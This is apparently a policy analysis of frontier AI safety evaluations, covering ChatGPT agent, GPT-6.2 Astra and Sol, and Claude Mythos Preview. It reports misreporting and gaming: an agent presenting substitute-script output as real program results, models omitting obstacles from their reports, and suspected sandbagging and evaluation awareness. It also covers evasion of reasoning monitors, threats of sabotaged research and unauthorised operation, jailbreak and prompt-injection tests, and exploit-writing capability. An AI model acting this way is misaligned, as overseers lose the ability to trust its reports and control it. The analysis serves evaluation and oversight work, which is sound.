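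Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity then spent three to five hours each with an unprotected version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. The model could do days of research in minutes. It also made errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars, and the experts thought a beginner would still need practical skills and judgement. They were most worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying. The High rating is defined by help to novices, so these findings are mixed evidence for it.

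The experts' findings were further from the Critical level. Specialists from the contractor Signature Science tested whether the unprotected model could help design new threats. The model summarised the published literature well, but the specialists found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

### What browsing and tools added

The best evidence on the tools comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that compared an unprotected ChatGPT agent with o3. Its testers used hard questions that o3 usually got wrong, to see whether the agent could answer them, and control questions that o3 could already answer.

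The agent failed on the 15 hard virology questions too. On ten questions that depended on a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With only ten questions, an agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each, would still get at least four right about 5% of the time. The testers had also picked questions that were difficult for o3, which can make any other model look better. But they picked the virology questions in a similar way, and the agent showed no advantage there, so the gain from searching is probably real.

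The agent's results were uneven on tasks that required tools. It scored almost perfectly on designing DNA fragments in code. It partly completed a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. When it could not install a specialised biology program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program. o3 had done the same after similar failures. An attacker who believed those results could waste a lot of time.

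Two virologists who tested the agent for about ten hours also found that it gave more accurate references than earlier models, including to obscure publications, and could handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single request. With o3, a user would have had to find and combine more of that information themselves. SecureBio concluded that the ability to retrieve and analyse many sources gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

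Browsing also makes test scores harder to interpret, because a model may find the answers to a published test online. In an earlier system card, OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the laboratory-instructions test, just above the median expert's score. After OpenAI did more to remove this contamination, o3's score fell below the expert median.

OpenAI addressed this problem in its hacking tests by focusing on results without browsing, and found the agent about as capable as o3. This is a reasonable way to compare the models' own skill, but it leaves out browsing, one of the features that made the product new. An attacker can use a method whether the model worked it out or looked it up. Running the same test with and without a tool, on questions whose answers are not online, would show how much the tool adds. OpenAI did this for some tests and found that browsing helped somewhat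 with unpublished questions on hands-on knowledge but not with reproducing AI research papers.

A test can also go wrong because the product changes during testing. While SecureBio was testing the agent on two of its private question sets, the agent stopped doing long searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3. If the testers had recorded only the scores, they might have concluded that the tools made the model worse.

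### The novice study

OpenAI also ran a study with people who had science or engineering backgrounds but no training in biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes about making a biological weapon, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. They could use search engines for both quizzes but ChatGPT agent for only one. The figures after ± give the 95% interval for each average.

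| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined using a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average with the agent − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

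The standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary. OpenAI set its limit at d = 0.6, meaning a gain of 0.6 standard deviations. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 23 points on the abrin quiz, so the limit there was a gain of about 14 points. The measured gain was 5.8 points, or a d of about 0.26.

OpenAI then tested whether the true effect was larger than 0.6 and found no significant evidence that it was (P = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). That result alone does not show that the effect is small, but a test of whether the effect was below 0.6 would give P values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The study is therefore evidence against a large effect, though only barely for abrin. A moderate effect remains possible, since the 95% interval for the abrin difference runs from about −3 to +15 points.

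The participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards on. If they gained little, either the model could not help much or the safeguards blocked its help, and the study cannot distinguish between the two. OpenAI classes the study as a safeguard test, so the result does not contradict the decision to rate the underlying capability as High. A third group using a model without safeguards would have made the result easier to interpret, as it did in Anthropic's jailbreak trial, but would also have exposed more people to dangerous information.

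OpenAI also uses the study to claim that people are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge by asking for it in harmless-looking pieces. This goes too far, because participants had an hour for each quiz, while an attacker in OpenAI's own threat model would have to use the model persistently for weeks or months.

### Protecting an agent that reads and acts

With a chat model, a filter can check the user's message and the reply. An agent also exchanges information with websites and other tools, so OpenAI's filters check those exchanges too. A fast classifier first picks out content about biology. A slower reasoning model then assesses whether the content gives detailed help with risky dual-use work or would help someone build a weapon.

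In tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and 74% of what it flagged was about biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it should have stopped, and about 65% of its flags were correct. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss less content.

ChatGPT agent also shows users its steps while it works, so information that the filters block from the final answer could briefly appear in those steps. OpenAI judged that this information would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm.

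Outside testers found weaknesses before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and could be exposed if that monitoring failed, but it found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way.

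OpenAI's prompt injection tests had mixed results. In the visual browser, the new model ignored irrelevant planted instructions 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the version of Operator based on o3. When an attack required the model to fetch private data, it resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the older product. These tests covered the model without its other protections. OpenAI limited the terminal's access to the internet, switched off ChatGPT's memory at launch, and made the agent pause on sensitive websites if the user stopped watching.

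### Rules for repeating an assessment

OpenAI and Anthropic tested these products before launch, but companies change products constantly and cannot run weeks of expert testing each time. Company policies and laws specify when a developer must reassess a model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated product that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on its safeguards already addresses the risk. Its examples include every frontier model the company releases and agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only staff use them. They also include significant new features that earlier reports no longer reasonably cover, and small updates with unexpectedly large gains. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The framework is voluntary. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*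 still applied it to Astra, shortly before the company announced the rewrite.

Anthropic's earlier rule was more exact. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, required a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective compute had increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results from a model had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods, so three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient make a ninefold increase. Anthropic measured fine-tuning and the other improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time.

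The interval was originally three months. Anthropic doubled it to six months in October 2024, after completing one round of tests three days late and deciding that a tight deadline encouraged rushed work.

Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on regularly scheduled Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the schedule as one report every three to six months. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its approach to updates on individual models between reports. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* also includes notes on how it covers unreleased models. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements, such as California's, in separate documents.

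The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding whether or not they sign. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from a year later. OpenAI says it must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. This could happen because of further training, a new use or integration that materially increases the risk, or a serious incident.

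OpenAI must also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both this law and the EU Code, but it gives detailed triggers only for models under the EU Act.

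| Rule | What prompts a new assessment or report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Voluntary, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's earlier policy | Four times the effective compute, six months of improvements, or the officer's decision | Voluntary, replaced in February 2026 |
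| Anthropic's present policy | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, plus updates on individual models | Voluntary, in force |
| EU Code of Practice | A material change in the accepted risk, with a check every six months | Voluntary to sign, under a binding law |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Law, in force |

### Several small updates

Suppose a company updates a model every six weeks, and each update multiplies its effective compute by 1.5. Each update falls well short of a fourfold increase, but four of them together multiply effective compute by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

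Anthropic's earlier rule would have required a full assessment at the fourth update, because it compared each model with the last one that had been fully assessed. But its measure could miss fine-tuning that made a model much more useful for a particular task with little extra computing power. In that case, only the six-month limit or the officer would prompt an assessment.

OpenAI's rule depends more on judgement. It calls for testing when an update brings an "unexpectedly significant" gain, but here every gain is small and expected. The company would have to notice that the latest update had brought the model within reach of a threshold, as it did with ChatGPT agent. That requires recent test results. OpenAI's policies allow for quick automated tests before deeper ones, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that OpenAI "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated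 model.

The six-month check under the EU Code compares a model with its state at the last update of its report, so it covers the combined effect of small changes. Anthropic's Risk Reports also limit how long such changes can go unexamined. But if the third update takes the model past a threshold 18 weeks after the last report, the next report could still be about two months away. SB 53 is the weakest at catching gradual change, because a developer could reasonably say that no single update is substantial.

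### A cheap model at last year's threshold

Suppose last year's best model reached a threshold for biological weapons. This year the company has a much stronger flagship and also releases a small, cheap model as capable as last year's best.

The cheap model is less capable than the flagship, but it could increase the total risk. If an answer from last year's model cost 10 cents and one from the cheap model costs half a cent, an attacker with 100 dollars can now get 20,000 answers instead of 1,000. The company also has a reason to weaken its filter, because a filter that costs half a cent per answer added 5% to the cost of the old model but doubles the cost of the new one.

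Anthropic's earlier rule was poorly suited to this case because it depended on whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. If the last one was the flagship, the cheap model would not meet either automatic condition, however close it was to the threshold. In practice, Anthropic did run biological tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model it released with Opus 4.

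OpenAI's framework handles it better because it compares the model with the threshold. It makes an exception for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. They ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the larger model did not reach High, but in this example it did, so the exception would not apply. OpenAI could still rely on its existing safeguards report if the cheap model had the same protections. It would need a new assessment if it released the model's weights, because users could then run the model without the filters.

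The laws may not cover capable models trained with less computing power. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. As training becomes more efficient, a company may be able to match last year's capabilities while staying below both thresholds. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on these thresholds, so this voluntary policy may cover models that the laws do not.

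### A new tool on an unchanged model

In the last example, the company connects an existing model to a new tool, such as equipment that can do laboratory work. The model's weights stay the same, so its effective compute does too. Under Anthropic's earlier rule, only the six-month limit or the officer's discretion could have prompted a comprehensive assessment. Under the current policy, the next Risk Report could cover the change, but it might come months after customers start using the tool.

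OpenAI's framework lists significant new features as a reason to reassess, and the EU Code, as OpenAI describes it, covers integrations that materially increase the risk. SB 53 is less clear because adding a tool may not count as modifying the model, so a law about models can easily miss a danger that comes from the product.

Customers can also connect tools to a model themselves, which gives the company no launch to review. The best preparation is to test the original model with powerful tools, even ones the company doesn't plan to sell. OpenAI's framework calls for tests with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities because someone may build a better scaffold later.

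None of these rules would have required Anthropic to test its computer-use tool for spam, because they concern catastrophic or systemic risks and spam is normally far less serious. Anthropic found the problem because its Safeguards team also tests for ordinary misuse. A company that tested new products only when one of these rules required it would probably have missed the problem.

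## GPT-6.2: when tests of successive models disagree

When new versions arrive every few months, a safeguards team often judges a model by how much it differs from the last one. This comparison is hard when the tests give conflicting results, as OpenAI's biology tests did in November 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its new frontier model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, on 17 November. It had begun releasing the previous Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, eleven weeks earlier. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both new models High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. It rates Astra, but not Sol, High in AI self-improvement.

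### What each biology test stands in for

No test can directly measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so each test is a proxy for part of the problem. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) names two concerns: people with minimal expertise recreating biological threats, and highly skilled people creating weapons.

Mowshowitz summarised how the results in the card compare with those of GPT-6 Astra.

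| Test | What it stands in for | GPT-6.2 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| High-level tests | Help for people with basic training | Slightly worse |
| Critical-level tests | Help with new threats | Slightly better overall |
| Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory | Laboratory work without a person | Much better |
| SecureBio's tests | Knowledge and skills useful for misuse | Better on some, worse on others |
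| Two experts' exercise | Coming up with new threats | Weak overall, in a new exercise |

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the newer tests. Sequitur gave the model a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design an experiment on three harmless organisms, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance after the start. This test is relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical level that concerns a model completing the whole process through connected equipment. However, the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, and a real one can go wrong in ways that the simulation's designers did not anticipate.

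For the experts' exercise, OpenAI invited two leading scientists in pandemic research to use a version of Astra without its usual restrictions. They used short, open-ended prompts of the kind a non-specialist might use to look for dangerous ideas, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI kept the details private because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. The exercise was a pilot, so there was no earlier result to compare it with.

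OpenAI also built two exploratory tests of general scientific ability. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. These estimates show whether the model could help researchers choose which ideas to test. The 21 results come from seven academics who had not yet made them public, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI grades a method's accuracy and novelty separately, since a model could score well on accuracy by copying a known method, or on novelty by proposing something that doesn't work. OpenAI sees the ability to invent methods as a possible route to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

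The mixed results did not change the High rating. They matter more for judging how close Astra is to Critical. OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical, and is working on four representative scenarios to guide its threat models and safeguards. Mowshowitz doubts that Astra belongs at Critical in biology, but he is not confident of this.

### Five explanations

Small changes in a score are often just noise. Suppose two models take the same 100 questions, and the newer one gets 5 right that the older one missed but misses 9 that the older one got right. Its score falls by 4 points. If the models were equally able, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. Chance could therefore explain a slight fall on the High-level tests, but it is less likely to explain a large gain like the one Sequitur found, unless that gain came from very few runs.

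**Changed training.** A model can lose points because it refuses more questions. OpenAI's October release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, shows how large this effect can be. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the results were:

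| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score, with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Approximate accuracy on the questions it answered | 89% | 86% |

The last row shows each score divided by the share of questions the model answered. These figures are approximate because the scores use each model's most common answer over 32 attempts. Even so, refusals can account for the whole 15-point gap.

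To correct for refusals, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each one as a right answer. For GPT-Rosalind-6 this score was 85.0%, above the indicative High threshold of 80%, while the uncorrected score was below it. The correction is cautious, because the model would probably have got some of the questions it refused wrong.

OpenAI adjusted how both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. If the tested versions refused more often than GPT-6 Astra, their scores could have fallen without any loss of ability. New training can also make a model worse at a subject, and training that improves its office work or coding may not improve its biology.

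Tests can disagree because they measure different abilities. A model can get much better at long tasks while barely improving at single questions. If it completes each step of a 20-step task correctly 90% of the time, it will finish the task without an error about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step, it will do so about 36% of the time, or three times as often.

OpenAI's tests of harmless science show a similar pattern. On the 99 medicinal chemistry problems in OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5% and GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, a difference of about one problem. On a benchmark of scientific work in a computer terminal, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 9 points, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model had no obvious reason to hide its ability in either test, so this is good evidence that question-answering and longer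 work improved at different rates. That difference in rates could explain why the High-level tests and Sequitur's test disagree.

The experts may also have been judging a separate ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five intended targets, with some help from specialised models. The researchers set the goal in those tests, whereas the two experts asked the model to come up with the idea itself, which may be much harder for it.

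**Weak elicitation.** The testers may not have brought out the new model's best performance, or may have tested the two models under different conditions. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected one of GPT-6 Astra's scores on a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search and the comparison models had not. Without the correction, a new model tested without search would have been compared with a score that was 2.4 points too high.

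GPT-6.2 Astra is also designed to do more with less text. This saves customers money, but a model that reasons more briefly may do worse on a difficult question unless testers let it reason at greater length. The experts deliberately used minimal prompts, so their result shows what an unskilled user might find. It is weak evidence about what a specialist could get from the same model, and OpenAI's Critical level is largely about specialists.

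**Evaluation awareness.** Mowshowitz suspects that Astra was less inclined to do well once it sensed that it was being tested, "whether or not that was a conscious choice". This is his best explanation of the biology results as a whole. He also sees possible signs of it in the model's answers to SecureBio and in some of its work for the UK AI Security Institute.

OpenAI's own findings make it reasonable to suspect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. But a model can recognise a test without deliberately underperforming on it. Mowshowitz admits that his worry comes more from sandbagging in general than from these particular scores.

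The testers read their results more directly. Sequitur found a large improvement, and the two experts described a weakness in the model's ability. OpenAI still judged Astra below Critical.

Astra also did well in other tests of dangerous abilities. It broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and it reached High in AI self-improvement. If it held back whenever it recognised a dangerous test, it should have held back in these tests too. Its score also rose sharply in Sequitur's simulation, which was as artificial as any of the biology tests.

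Mowshowitz's explanation could still be right despite these objections if the model held back only when the biology looked dangerous. Sequitur used harmless organisms, so its test may not have triggered this behavior. But holding back selectively would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in training, because OpenAI trains its models to be unhelpful with biological weapons. A model might learn to give weak answers to questions it once openly refused. Counting refusals would miss this, and the score would understate the model's ability whether or not the behavior counts as sandbagging.

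### Evidence that would separate them

Differences in ability between the models, more refusals and noise can explain most of the pattern, but the published evidence cannot rule out deliberate underperformance. OpenAI or an outside tester could run the following checks.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat the tests and compare the two models question by question | The difference shrinks or changes direction |
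| More refusals | Remove the refusals from both models | The new model catches up |
| Different abilities | Pair each dangerous test with a harmless one of the same length and format | Both show the same change |
| Weak elicitation | Give both models the same tools and a larger reasoning budget | The new model's score keeps rising |
| Evaluation awareness | Make the same task look more or less like a test | The score falls when the model recognises the test |

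No single check is decisive. A model might do better on a rewritten task because the new wording is clearer, so testers should give both models the rewritten task and compare how each model's results change. They can also train each model briefly on correct answers to similar questions. If the new model improves much more than the old one, it probably had an ability it was not using.

Mowshowitz wishes OpenAI had been more curious about why some scores fell. This complaint is fair, because a developer that investigates only surprising gains will miss cases in which a stronger model looks weaker.

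### How evaluation awareness can hide progress

Even if evaluation awareness did not cause the fall in Astra's scores, it is a serious problem for anyone tracking models over time. A test that always understates ability by the same amount can still show a trend. But if models become better at recognising tests, the size of the error changes.

Suppose an older model can answer 60% of a set of questions. It recognises 20% of them as a test and, on those, performs half as well as it could. Its successor can answer 70% but recognises 60% as a test:

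- Older model: 60 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 54%
- Newer model: 70 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 49%

The newer model's ability is 10 points higher, but its score is 5 points lower. A safeguards team that looked only at the scores might postpone protections just as they were becoming necessary.

Developers can measure only some of this awareness. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's reasoning, in its written chain of thought, about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra already did. A count of written remarks would miss these cases, and could fall just because the model had learned to leave such remarks out.

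The problem also affects tests of behaviour, where a model that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would in normal use. OpenAI warned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The UK institute called the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

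Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to decide when to designate a model as a precaution. Anthropic designated Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI could not rule out a Critical ability in biology from a low score alone if the model might have been holding back. But if that suspicion were enough, every later model that recognised tests would have to count as Critical too. A developer needs a specific sign of withheld ability, such as a large gain after brief training or a lower score on a dangerous task than on its harmless counterpart.

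For now, an error would matter less because OpenAI already applies its strictest protections to Astra for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz says he would be more worried otherwise. But safeguards against hacking do not automatically stop a conversation about biology, so OpenAI still needs the biology tests to decide when to tighten its biology filters.

### Why Astra reached High in AI self-improvement and Sol did not

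OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because a model that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can carry out the research by itself.

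OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 family in mid-2026 and said in its system card that none of the three models had reached High. But its models were improving quickly. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on an internal set of tasks drawn from real AI research. An OpenAI researcher also had Sol further train Luna, the smallest model in the family, from a fairly loose prompt. Another said a team of senior researchers might have done this work in the past. One such project was not enough for OpenAI to rate Sol High.

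For GPT-6.2, OpenAI used five tests in two stages.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why a past OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
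| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train and refine a model on competition data, for comparison with reference solutions |

The Initial Stage tests cover single pieces of engineering. The Secondary Stage tests are closer to running a research project, because the model has to choose what to change, try it, and use the result to decide what to do next. They also produce results that OpenAI can check automatically, such as training time or accuracy on data the model has not seen.

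Mowshowitz calls the change in the NanoGPT result a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful once it is good enough at a task. One reason is that a modest gain in reliability at each step of a long task can make a large difference to the final result.

Sol is much closer to Astra on other measures. It came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. The two also scored very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but they differed substantially on several other tests. A general score can therefore hide differences in the specific ability a threshold covers, so OpenAI was right to use tests specific to AI research.

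Sol's lower price is a reason for some caution about its lower rating. If Sol also costs a fifth as much on research tasks, a user could run it five times for the price of one Astra run and keep the best result. That would work well on tasks like NanoGPT, where a user can easily measure which attempt is fastest. OpenAI could check how much this matters by comparing the models at equal cost.

High is defined by how much the model helps OpenAI's staff, and none of the five tests measures that directly. A model might do well on tasks with a clear score but badly at choosing which question to study. Mowshowitz considers the tests incomplete, but good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. Outsiders cannot easily check that experience. OpenAI had little to gain from an inflated result here, since a High rating brings extra obligations, and Mowshowitz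 credits the company for admitting that the model had reached High.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms that Sol remained below the High threshold. Astra is the first High-tier model OpenAI has released to customers, but much of the danger begins earlier, when the company's own researchers start using it.

OpenAI's threat model includes two ways this could go wrong:

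- **Corrupted research.** A model could alter the results of a test, produce unsuitable training data, add weaknesses to research software, or mislead researchers about an experiment. This could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. If it got past automated checks and human review, it could weaken the safety measures for later models.
- **Unauthorised operation.** A research agent might obtain login details or model weights and use them to run outside the company's control.

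OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions could corrupt research. Suppose a model tests a new safety filter, fails to run a third of the cases and reports only the success rate on the rest. The researchers might rely on a filter that does not work, even if the model did not intend to deceive them.

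OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening the containment of internal training and testing. Mowshowitz thinks these measures would not be enough when they mattered most. He thinks monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but that monitoring the reasoning will soon have little value. Astra's greater ability to evade such monitors supports his concern, though OpenAI found it only in some tests. Checking the work itself, such as by rerunning an experiment, does not depend on the model's reasoning being honest.

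### Tests that have no threshold yet

The largest reported change in the biology results was on Sequitur's simulated laboratory work. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result on this test would indicate a concerning level of uplift. Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench are also exploratory.

Exploratory tests can reveal changes that older, saturated tests miss, because successive models can still score differently on a test of several weeks' laboratory work. They also give the developer a baseline. If OpenAI runs the same simulation on its next three models, it will have a better idea of whether the jump to GPT-6.2 was unusual.

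These tests are a poor basis for a release decision because nobody has established how their scores relate to harm. Suppose a model completes 60% of the simulated work, up from 30%. The remaining 40% could include the one step that defeats most attackers, or only minor tasks that a person could easily finish. Unless the company set a limit in advance, it could use the result to justify either releasing the model or withholding it.

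Small samples are another problem. If a model judged 15 of Bio-Probe's 21 results correctly, its score would be 71%, but the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 86%. At the lower end, the model would do no better than a coin toss. The test will also lose some of its value as the academics publish their results, because later models may be trained on the answers.

General scientific ability is hard to interpret for a different reason. A high EUREKA-Bench score would be good news for medical research, and most users would apply that ability to legitimate work. To use the score as a threshold for danger, OpenAI would have to show that models with higher scores also give more help with the steps in a threat model. The two experts' exercise could supply part of that evidence if OpenAI repeated it with several models and a wider range of prompts.

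Sequitur's test is closer to having a usable threshold. OpenAI could ask experienced scientists to do the same simulated work and test whether success in the simulation predicts success with real, harmless samples. It could also use its four planned scenarios to identify the steps that matter most. It would then need to publish the threshold before testing the next model.

Until then, OpenAI could require further work after a sharp rise on these tests, such as a repeat by another organisation or a longer session with experts, without changing the model's rating. This rule would work much like Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels. A jump like the one Sequitur found would then definitely affect what OpenAI does next, even while nobody can say how dangerous it is.

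## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability

In early 2026 Anthropic had to respond to a sharp rise in its models' hacking ability, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold. On 24 February it gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Tests showed that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but said it would not release it to the public.

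To break into software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone misuse the program, and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The evidence for a jump in ability is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic found before release

Most of Anthropic's existing tests were too easy to measure the change. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview solved 35 puzzles from hacking competitions on all ten attempts at each. On a harder test, which involved reproducing 1,507 known flaws in real software from short descriptions, it scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which narrows the gap.

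Anthropic then tested whether the model could write exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser, using flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably across 250 attempts, but nearly all its successful runs used the same two flaws, which makes the result weaker evidence of broad skill. With those two flaws removed, it still did better than earlier models. The test left out some of the browser's defences.

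The model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But outside testers reported that an early version could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial network or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

When Anthropic announced the model, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. Six weeks later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from two new tests and an updated version of a third.

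| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in a browser component | Full control in 21 | None for any other model with the standard software |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws in widely used programs | 157 successes | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench, 12 contracts that run on a blockchain | 35 million dollars taken in simulation | About 20 million for the next-best model tested |

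Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude trials on the first two tests. The researchers who built ExploitBench checked its results and transcripts.

### Where the ability came from

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking skills to "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". On this account, the hacking skills came with general progress in programming. This is plausible because finding a flaw requires reading code closely, and writing an exploit requires repeated trial and correction.

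The model also improved in many areas besides hacking. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that the score rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview. The models came out two months apart, and a gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

However, coding and hacking scores would also rise together if the training had included many security exercises. A developer could separate the two explanations by training two smaller models, one with security material and one without, and comparing them.

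If Anthropic's explanation is right, a developer cannot avoid the danger by leaving hacking out of the training. Any model that becomes much better at programming would need new hacking tests, even if nobody had tried to improve its hacking ability.

### Project Glasswing and wider access

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for defence. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The programme aimed to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had models of similar ability.

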